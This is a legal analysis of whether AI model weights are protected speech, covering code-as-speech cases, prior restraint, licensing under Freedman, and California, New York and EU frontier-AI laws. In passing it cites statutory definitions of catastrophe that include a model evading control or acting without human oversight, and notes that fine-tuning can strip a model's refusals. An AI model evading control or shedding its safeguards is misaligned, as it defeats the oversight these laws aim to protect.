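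*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) supports him up to a point. Someone had secretly recorded a phone call between union leaders and passed on the recording. The Supreme Court treated the delivery like handing out a pamphlet, although no one can read a recording by eye. On Krause's reading, what mattered was that the delivery was meant to give the recipient the speakers' words.

Unlike a recording, which plays back the same conversation for everyone, a model produces text that depends on the prompt, so one user may get an argument for a policy and the next an argument against it. Paradis accepts that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, and that they generally do not convey a definite idea as a sentence does. He doubts that either fact matters under existing law, because the First Amendment also protects music and nonsense verse. Justice Samuel Alito suggested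 in *Moody* that the strictest test should apply only to laws that target the expression of discrete ideas, but Paradis thinks the Court would have to revisit decades of decisions to adopt that view.

So weights cannot be excluded merely because people cannot read them. The more serious objection is that, even after a computer decodes them, they contain no particular message that anybody put there. A developer could answer that an overall slant is enough, as in the Fox News example. That answer is more convincing for a model built to express a point of view than for a general-purpose model meant to discuss anything.

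Paradis confines his argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding or the game of Go has only the protection that scientific data have. On his view, a government could more freely restrict a model that designs proteins than one that discusses them. That distinction could help a legislature worried about biological weapons, although a single model can increasingly do both.

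### Training choices as editorial judgement

Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, focuses mainly on outputs, but he also uses *Moody* to defend developers' decisions about the model itself. He thinks selecting training data, setting alignment objectives (the behaviour a developer trains a model towards) and shaping guardrails are editorial choices, like those of a newspaper editor or parade organiser. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection might depend on some human choice about the particular output, which Barthold rejects as unworkable.

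Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, thinks that a law regulating the contents of the documents in which companies set out their models' values would face First Amendment problems. These documents are easier to classify as speech than weights are, since people write them in ordinary prose for other people to read.

These arguments are strongest against a law that tells developers which opinions their models should express. Salib and his co-authors, who are on the other side of the debate, agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Such a law might fail even if weights are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling pharmacies' records of doctors' prescriptions, even assuming that the records were a mere commodity. Krause reads the Court as doing so because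 the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. By the same reasoning, a state that banned the release of only conservative models could not defend the ban by saying that it was just regulating a file.

A rule against releasing models that can help someone make a pathogen is different because it does not depend on the developer's opinions. The developer can also express its editorial choices through a hosted model, which gives the same answers. Barthold's argument would be a stronger objection to a law that requires particular guardrails than to one that only forbids publication. A law that regulates training or hosting to avoid free speech problems could therefore still be challenged.

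### Algorithms on one side, weights on the other

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a position between the two camps. Both work at organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and they want a government approval process for powerful models. They nevertheless think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model. Engineers write these algorithms in Python, discuss them and learn them on university courses. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights.

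Mark and Scher compare a language model to a skyscraper. A building can be expressive, and its plans communicate ideas to engineers and masons, but its lift shafts, fire exits and foundations do not gain First Amendment protection just because they are part of an expressive building. Mark and Scher admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the expressive parts of a skyscraper can be separated, at least in thought, from the parts that hold it up, whereas a language model's function is to produce expression. They reply that engineers do not exchange ideas by discussing trillions of weights one at a time.

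They also rely on *Bernstein*, saying that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. But the majority expressed no opinion on object code, so the comparison with weights has less support than they suggest.

Paradis would divide the same software the opposite way. He treats algorithms as instructions, which courts usually let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and weights as pure speech, which deserves strict scrutiny. They differ because Mark and Scher consider who writes and reads a file, while Paradis considers what went into it. The code cases support Mark and Scher more, because the judges in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* all looked for communication between people. Paradis's best authority is *Moody*, but that case was not about distributing software.

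A language model's function is to produce expression, which also complicates the government's position. The program in *Corley* was dangerous because it unlocked DVDs, which has nothing to do with ideas. But a regulator who tests whether a language model will explain how to grow a pathogen is judging the content of text. Salib and his co-authors say that a law like SB 1047 restricts weights because of what they do, not what they express. That is plainly true of a model that breaks into computers on its own, but harder to argue when the danger lies in instructions that a person reads and follows. Even then, they expect a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, or to put the instructions in a category of speech that governments can restrict, such as speech integral to a crime.

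### A right to download or a right to use?

Some defences of open weights rest on the rights of users rather than developers. In a statement against export controls on language models, EFF argues that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools". Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He says the government could not ban a video game, even though nobody reads its object code, because the ban would stop people from playing it. But most users of AI models reach them through a company's servers and never need the weights. The argument therefore supports a right to use a model, which access to a hosted model will usually satisfy. Salib and his co-authors add that the First Amendment protects tools for expression less strongly than it protects speech.

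A hosted model is not always a full substitute, though. The host can refuse a question, change the model overnight or keep a record of what each person asked. Barthold cites cases on the right to receive information that are useful here. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. If people could use powerful models only through a host, they would also have to approach someone before they could get an answer. The comparison is weaker because they would be approaching a company rather than the government, but it would be much closer if a law required hosts to check and record their customers' identities.

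*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is the closest precedent for protecting a model on a home computer. The Court overturned a man's conviction for having obscene films in his house, and Barthold infers that people should also be free to use a language model at home. But two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court refused to extend that right to supplying obscene material. *Stanley* might therefore help someone who already has a copy of the weights, but it gives little help to a developer who wants to post them.

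Trevino and Nikolich attach listeners' rights to a model's outputs, not its weights. That seems right for most purposes, so listeners can rarely insist on a download. An exception would arise if hosted models left out something people were entitled to hear. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court would not hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books of every kind. If a government banned open releases and also pressed every host to avoid some lawful subject, users could argue that the download was their only way to reach it, though this would be hard to argue while several hosts were competing to offer the same answers.

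Scientists have a better reason to want the file itself. Rozenshtein considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph, which is also meaningless to most people. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not as a description of anything. That is true of most downloads, but a developer may publish weights with a paper so that other researchers can check the results, and they cannot do much of that work through a chat window. This argument supports a right to download only for people who study models, and a government could answer that it would let them have the weights under supervision.

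A developer might release weights as a protest against AI regulation. Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would then apply to the upload itself, but the government would still win if its rule passed intermediate scrutiny. Salib and his co-authors give the example of a ban on fires during a dry year, which a state may enforce even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. A protester could also make the same point by publishing a harmless model.

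### A sample release under the Third Circuit's approach

Suppose a company in Pennsylvania wants to publish a technical paper, a few hundred lines of Python inference code and a 60-gigabyte file of weights, but a state law forbids all three. If the company sued, under Krause's 2026 opinion it would have to show that the law burdens a use of each item that communicates ideas. Her five considerations might apply as follows.

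| Consideration | Paper | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose and equations | Source code | Billions of numbers, neither source code nor object code |
| Use in context | People read it | Engineers read and adapt it, and computers run it | Most recipients run the model, and a few study it |
| Who communicates with whom | Authors with readers | Programmers with each other and with machines | Mainly the developer with a machine, and arguably with users through the outputs |
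| Purpose | To explain methods and results | To run the model and show how it works | To produce outputs |
| What it communicates | The authors' findings | The order and form of the calculations | Disputed |

The company hardly needs the test to prove that the paper is speech. The inference code would probably count as speech too if engineers explained in sworn statements how they learn from such code, as cryptographers did for Bernstein. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That assessment seems fair for readable code like this.

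The weights are much harder to defend as speech. A complaint that only called them scientific and political expression would fail, just as Defense Distributed's did. A better one would name researchers who examine weights, explain how they use them to check the paper's claims, and describe what the company tried to express through its choice of training data. The company might then win for some uses and not others, because Krause asked about the particular use that a law burdens. Sending the weights to a university laboratory could count as communication, while selling them to a business that wants a customer-service chatbot might not. A public upload serves both groups, and Krause did not explain how a court should treat it.

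The company could also argue that it communicates with users through its model's text. *Corley* left open the possibility of protecting code that engages a user's mind, and people do think about a chatbot's answers. The state would reply that the answers do not come from the company in any meaningful sense. Krause also quotes law professor Robert Post, who says that navigation charts lack protection because they invite people to rely on them. Someone who asks a model for a safe dose of a drug relies on it in much the same way, unlike someone who asks it for objections to an essay.

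The Supreme Court could replace this test if it grants the petition from Defense Distributed (2026). A broader rule would help the Pennsylvania company with its inference code, but the company would still have to persuade a judge that weights are communicative.

### Does interpretability research make weights readable?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. In 2024 Salib and his co-authors cited this work as evidence that weights are unreadable, since a team of leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. A year later, Mark and Scher wrote that researchers still largely did not understand how models work inside.

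But researchers have found some recognisable content inside models. In May 2024 a team at Anthropic reported that it had recorded the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet as it processed text, then trained a second network to break that activity into recurring patterns. One pattern became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

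Results like this make it hard to argue that nobody could ever find meaning in weights. They do not show that anyone can read weights directly, because the team had to run the model and analyse what happened. Rozenshtein had already allowed for that kind of analysis. Still, the audience for speech can be small and need special equipment, and the code cases never required that the general public understand a program.

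The larger difficulty is that these researchers are making discoveries, as a geologist does by studying a rock, rather than receiving a message. Interpretability researchers often find things that a model's developers did not know about, so it is hard to describe the developers as communicating them. Much of what the researchers learn is also about the model itself, which is the same problem Kerr illustrates with the padlock.

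Weights produced by Tracr, a tool that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, are one exception. Tracr converts a short program written by a person into the weights of a small model, which other researchers use to test their interpretability methods. A person has decided what the weights should do, and the intended audience studies them to work out how they do it. A court that accepted Bernstein's Snuffle as speech might well accept these weights too.

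Nobody yet writes a large language model by hand. For ordinary releases, interpretability supports a researcher's claim to access the weights more strongly than it supports a developer's claim that publishing them is speech. That could change if engineers learned to edit large models by hand and published the weights to show colleagues what they had done.

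## Why is a rule against publishing weights more exposed than a rule on training or hosting?

If a court treats weights as speech, how strictly it reviews a law restricting them depends heavily on whether the law applies before publication. A rule that stops a developer from uploading a file resembles old English press licensing, while a rule about testing or hosting lets the developer publish whenever it likes. But the difference is smaller than this suggests, because some hosting rules also restrict speech and some publication rules are not prior restraints.

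### What the government has had to prove

The modern law of prior restraint begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper whose nine issues accused the police chief and others, often in antisemitic language, of tolerating gangsters. A judge permanently forbade its publishers to produce it or anything similar. The U.S. Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional by five votes to four.

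Minnesota argued that scandal provokes assaults and other crimes. The Court answered that a power to prevent publication would be a worse evil, and that the proper remedy for a harmful article is punishment after publication. It allowed a few exceptions, including for publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime, for obscenity and for incitement to violence. The Court did not define which restrictions count as prior restraints, and CECC notes that later cases did little to clarify this.

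The publishers in *Near* could have escaped the order by proving that their charges were true and that they had printed them for good reasons. The Court thought this made the law worse, because a legislature that could demand such proof from one newspaper could demand it from all of them. Many proposals for AI licensing similarly require the developer to show that its model is safe before releasing it.

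In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint. The Court's unsigned opinion is very short, and the justices added six concurrences and three dissents, according to Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, so the case has no agreed test. Lawyers often rely on Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which one other justice joined. Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". A warning that a model might one day help an unknown attacker would not meet that standard.

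### The hydrogen bomb article

A federal judge did find the standard met eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The government sued when the magazine decided to publish anyway. Judge Robert Warren of the Eastern District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the secret parts.

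Warren found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not believe a reader could build one from it, because that takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists. The magazine said its information was already public. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose published work the defence had relied on, swore that he knew of no public source for the main design ideas, and Warren agreed that some were new. A statute also specifically prohibited disclosing such data. Warren noted that the Pentagon Papers case had involved no such statute, and that those documents described events at least three years old.

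The judge's main argument was that his two possible mistakes carried a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war.

A government defending a rule against publishing weights would probably make the same argument, since nobody can recall a file that people have copied. But Warren had a specific text to examine, and the government wanted only certain technical passages removed. He thought readers could debate nuclear policy without them. Officials cannot delete a few dangerous passages from a file of weights, so an order against the file would also stop every harmless use of that copy.

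*Progressive* is also weak precedent because Warren's order was preliminary, meant to last only until a final decision, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. In September 1979, before an appeals court had ruled, a small Wisconsin newspaper published a California computer programmer's letter about the hydrogen bomb. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, The Harvard Crimson reported. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* entry. A dispute over weights could end the same way, with a court order against one publisher while someone else posts them.

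### What Freedman requires of a licence

In *Near* and the two national-security cases, the government went to court to stop particular publications. A licensing scheme instead requires everyone to get an official's permission before publishing. The Supreme Court set the main conditions for such schemes in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about an Irish uprising, without submitting it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* calls the film unobjectionable, yet his challenge took two years to reach the Supreme Court. The justices unanimously overturned his conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a state may require films in advance only under these conditions:

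1. The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must "either issue a license or go to court to restrain showing of the film", as an encyclopedia entry on *Freedman v. Maryland* quotes the opinion. Any restraint before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
3. The court must decide promptly.

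Suppose an agency licenses the release of weights on these terms and has 30 days to review each model. A developer submits its weights and test results, and by the deadline the agency must either approve the release or ask a judge to block it. In court, the agency has to prove that the model has a capability the statute forbids, so the developer wins if the tests are inconclusive.

This reverses the usual rule for risky products. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective. The *Freedman* conditions also leave little time for testing. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after it began selling access, but a careful laboratory study of what people can do with a model may take months. A longer deadline would be harder to defend, because a release can lose much of its value while competitors publish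 newer models.

The conditions do not fit models perfectly either. Maryland's censors could refuse a film by proving that it was obscene, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. There is no equivalent category for dangerous models. Even if its procedure met the conditions, the agency would still need a lawful reason to refuse a licence. It would have to place the model in an existing unprotected category, such as speech integral to a crime, or show that the statute's ban on a particular capability passes constitutional scrutiny.

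The Supreme Court is more lenient with permit rules that do not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit requirement for large events in city parks without imposing the full *Freedman* procedure. It still required that officials have adequate standards to guide their decisions and that applicants have access to a court.

### Mark, Scher and Vagle on licensing

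In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) considers how a government approval process for powerful models could meet these requirements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the paper, calls it a starting point. Mark and Scher, the project's supervisor, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they advise legislators to assume strong protection when writing the law.

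They classify a licence for open release as a prior restraint, along with a licence to offer a model through an API. They recommend clear approval criteria as well as the *Freedman* safeguards. In their view, an approval process with published criteria is far from censorship because it tests for dangerous abilities, not opinions. If a court agreed that the tests were content-neutral, it would apply intermediate scrutiny and might not require the full safeguards.

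Mark and Scher admit that a court might disagree. Most tests examine text, so an agency could appear to be judging what a model says. Training a model to pass these tests might also unintentionally change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

Mark and Scher therefore defend a rule against publishing weights under strict scrutiny by relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous model would similarly give attackers resources they lack.

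*Holder* gives less support to a rule against publishing weights than they suggest. The Court stressed that the law covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations. People remained free to speak independently, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group.

In October 2026 Vagle gave similar advice, arguing that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because if a legislature omits the protections and a court decides that weights are speech, the judge may strike down the entire scheme, as Patel did in Bernstein's case.

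But if the agency carries the burden of proof, a model whose danger is uncertain gets released, and the release is permanent. *Freedman* reduces this problem slightly by allowing a brief hold while a judge considers the case, but the hold can't last until scientists are sure.

### The O'Brien test and product regulation

If a court decides that weights are speech but that the law restricting them is content-neutral, it will probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had practical reasons, unrelated to his message, for keeping draft cards intact.

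Under *O'Brien*, a law must be within the government's power, further "an important or substantial governmental interest" that is unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Salib and colleagues think a safety law like SB 1047 would pass this test. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important interest, they argue, since the Court has accepted much smaller ones, such as preserving access to broadcast television. The government would still have to show that the rule reduces the danger, which would be difficult if people could download an equally capable model from another country.

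The rule must also be reasonably narrow. A ban limited to models that show a dangerous capability in testing leaves developers free to publish other models, and people can still use the restricted ones through a host. A ban on every model above a certain size would stop many harmless releases. Salib and his co-authors say a court should strike down a scheme if officials reject every safety certificate without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no model can meet.

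The hardest requirement to meet is that the government's purpose be unrelated to expression. Defenders of capability rules reply that governments test cars and aircraft before people use them, and that a model is another product that can injure people. Salib and his co-authors argue that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what source code does, even though source code is much more expressive than weights.

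The reply works well for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, since a tester can check whether it can break into a simulated network, but less well for a model that gives advice about growing a virus. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the *O'Brien* test because the law applied to the plaintiffs only when they communicated a message. A developer would argue that a regulator who grades a model's answers about viruses is also restricting messages.

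A legislature could strengthen its position by basing the rule on how much a model helps novices complete a laboratory task, rather than on whether an official dislikes the model's text. Researchers could measure this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how many in each group complete the task. A challenger could still argue that the help consists of information, so better testing would not completely settle the question.

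The comparison with other products is also partly circular. A pill is not speech, so requiring approval for a drug is not a prior restraint. Before a court treats model approval the same way, it has to decide either that weights are not speech or that the law targets something other than their expression.

### Four provisions for one dangerous model

Suppose that a Californian company trains a language model and runs such a study. With the model, far more novices complete important steps towards making a dangerous virus than with a search engine. The company wants to publish the weights. A legislature is considering four rules:

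1. Licence: a developer needs an agency's approval before publishing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. Ban: it is a crime to publish weights while knowing that the model exceeds a set score in this kind of study.
3. Testing: a developer must run specified tests during training and report the results to the agency.
4. Monitoring: a company that sells access to such a model must watch for attempts to make weapons and suspend the accounts involved.

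| Rule | Expression or function? | Does it act before publication? | If weights are speech | If weights are not speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Function, if the criteria are clear; broad discretion would let officials favour some speakers | Yes, developers must wait for approval | Prior restraint; probably fails because it holds back every large model | Rational basis; probably survives |
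| Ban | Mainly function, but the danger comes from information | It may deter publication, but punishment comes afterwards | Intermediate or strict scrutiny; could go either way | Rational basis; probably survives |
| Testing | Function, although the report is speech | Yes, but it does not stop publication | Little or no scrutiny for the tests, and more for some reports; probably survives | Same |
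| Monitoring | Mainly use; expression if the host must block answers | No, it applies to hosted access | Depends on whether the answers are speech; a narrow rule probably survives | Same |

If weights are speech, the licence is the most exposed of the four. It makes every developer of a large model wait because a few models may be dangerous. Clear criteria and the *Freedman* safeguards would help, but the government would still have to justify holding back all the harmless models. A legislature could improve the rule by requiring a licence only after a model has shown a dangerous capability.

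The ban is harsher on this company because no agency can approve the release, but it is easier to defend. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as orders that forbid communication in advance. A criminal law usually punishes people afterward, so the heavy presumption against prior restraints would probably not apply. If the court also considered the ban content-neutral, the government would have a good chance of winning, as it did in *Corley*. Under strict scrutiny, the government would need convincing evidence that the study measured a serious danger and that milder rules would not work.

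But the ban might not prevent the release. If prosecutors learned that the company planned to upload the weights the next morning, they would have to wait for the crime or ask a judge to block the upload. The judge's order would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

The testing rule leaves the company free to publish even if the results are alarming. The company could object to the reporting duty, since the First Amendment also limits laws that force people to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it required social media companies to explain how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A report that 14 of 40 novices completed a laboratory task is much more factual than those explanations. A duty to report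 whether the model's answers express extremist views would be more like the California law.

The monitoring rule concerns a copy of the model that stays on the host's servers. The rule does not stop the company from giving the weights to anyone, so it hardly matters whether they are speech.

If weights are not speech, the company could no longer call the licence or the ban a direct restriction on its expression, and the government would usually need only a rational reason for either rule. The agency would still need authority from the legislature and would have to treat applicants fairly. A few free-speech claims would remain, for example if a laboratory published weights so that other researchers could check a paper, or if a state banned only models that produce political views it dislikes.

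Users could also argue that the ban restricts a tool for expression. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, although ink and paper are not speech. That tax fell mainly on a few large newspapers, while the ban would apply to any publisher of a sufficiently dangerous model. Users could still get answers from a hosted copy, so this argument looks weak.

Assuming that weights are not speech changes little for the testing and monitoring rules, because the company's reports are still speech and the model's answers may be too. If the answers are speech but the weights are not, a rule that makes hosts block certain answers could face a stronger free-speech challenge than a ban on publishing the weights.

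Publication rules face the strongest objection if weights are speech and the law requires permission before release. If weights are not speech, or the law only punishes publication afterwards, a poorly written hosting rule may be more vulnerable.

### Speech problems in training and hosting rules

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that an AI system's output is speech, not conduct. He thinks people are better off with that rule than with one that lets the government decide which answers a model may give. If courts agree, a law that orders hosts to block answers about pathogens could count as content-based, even if its purpose is safety. A rule that requires hosts to suspend customers who are trying to build a weapon is legally safer because it targets their conduct. It could still raise First Amendment problems if "suspicious" use included ordinary questions about disease.

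Frazier warns that training rules become vulnerable to free speech challenges when they go beyond testing and security and dictate which views a model should express. A rule that excludes detailed laboratory protocols from training data is easier to defend than one that requires "balanced" political texts, although both affect what the model can output.

Governments can also require licences for hosted models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and the department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without first asking for public comment. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving people access to a hosted model counts as an export. A host that must obtain a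 licence before serving customers can make much the same prior-restraint argument as a developer that wants to publish weights.

An executive order rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that this promise means little if officials can severely restrict a model after its release whenever they become alarmed. Clear criteria and prompt court review would address that complaint for hosted and open models alike.

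The export regulations are more lenient toward publication. They exempt software that is already widely available, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as protecting free access to information. A federal rule of January 2025 that briefly controlled the export of weights also exempted published ones, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* notes, so a developer could put a model outside those controls by publishing it.

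## What do current laws require before and after weights are published?

No US state's AI safety law lets an official stop a developer from publishing a model's weights because the model is dangerous. California and New York require some developers to publish information about a model by the time they release it. The European Union can restrict a model after examining it. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have let a court block a dangerous release.

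### SB 1047, the bill California rejected

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training began, the bill required the developer to secure the weights, write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

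The bill would also have barred developers from making a model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, with no exemption for open-weight models. No agency would have issued permits, so the developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have sued over a bad judgement. The remedies included damages and an injunction. A request for an injunction before the upload would have raised the prior-restraint problem directly.

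The bill defined a full shutdown to include only the copies that the developer controls. The duty to shut a model down therefore did not rule out open weights, even though a developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The duty to report safety incidents was also limited to copies under the developer's control. Before release, however, the developer had to consider what other people might do to the model. Its safety protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for later changes, including the removal of safeguards.

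Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. For smaller changes, the drafters tried to keep the original developer responsible by covering "derivatives" of its model. But read literally, and apparently by mistake, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Few people would need to spend that much to remove a model's refusals.

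### SB 53 and the duty to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), also has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so uploading the weights counts as deployment.

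A developer's duties depend on its revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report by the time of release that lists details such as the model's languages and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and their results in the report. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

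Suppose the Californian company whose model helped novices make a virus is large enough for all of these duties to apply. It must summarise the study, although it may redact details to protect public safety, and it can upload the weights when it publishes the report. An employee who assesses such risks could warn the Attorney General beforehand, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to delay the release. If the company had promised in its own framework not to release such a model, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises less is less exposed to penalties.

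The penalty section mentions only large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish the short report, though the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

After release, a developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. This rule works less well for open weights. Such incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open-weight licence usually authorises modification. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, whoever caused it. A hosted model's developer might find signs of such harm in its own records, but a developer that has published the weights may first learn of it from the news.

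SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A 2025 draft would have required developers only to disclose whether they kept that ability, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require this disclosure.

The law mostly does not cover people who modify someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so the better reading is that someone who spends a few hours fine-tuning a downloaded model is not a frontier developer. The law could also be read to cover anyone who fine-tunes a very large model, because the compute count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning.

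The threshold also excludes some well-known open-weight models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even if every chip had run at that speed throughout, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about one-thirteenth of California's threshold. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

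### New York's registration requirement

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. The sponsors wanted to make sure the act covered the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and had reportedly used the technique.

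Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of this with the text of SB 53. She signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments remove both the ban on dangerous releases and the distillation provision.

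The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), is close to SB 53 but stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, by filing a statement that gives their identity, owners and contacts and by paying a share of the regulator's costs. The act gives the regulator no safety grounds for rejecting a statement, so this is not a licence in the usual sense. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must register.

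The act covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A file that anyone can download will probably end up running there, so a developer in another state or country may be covered too. But it would be hard to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no assets or business in the United States.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other developers' models. Under these definitions, the seven companies that offered Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published it would have no duties in New York or California for hosting it. The laws address risk by regulating the developer, so they require little of the companies that still have some control once the weights are public.

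When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote in a memorandum that if someone else had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended act omits this sentence, but it lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

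### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act places four duties on developers of general-purpose models: keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains. A restrictive licence does not qualify for this exemption, and Kimi K3's may not because it sets extra terms for large hosts.

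The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. By the calculation above, gpt-oss-120b would fall just below this limit. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

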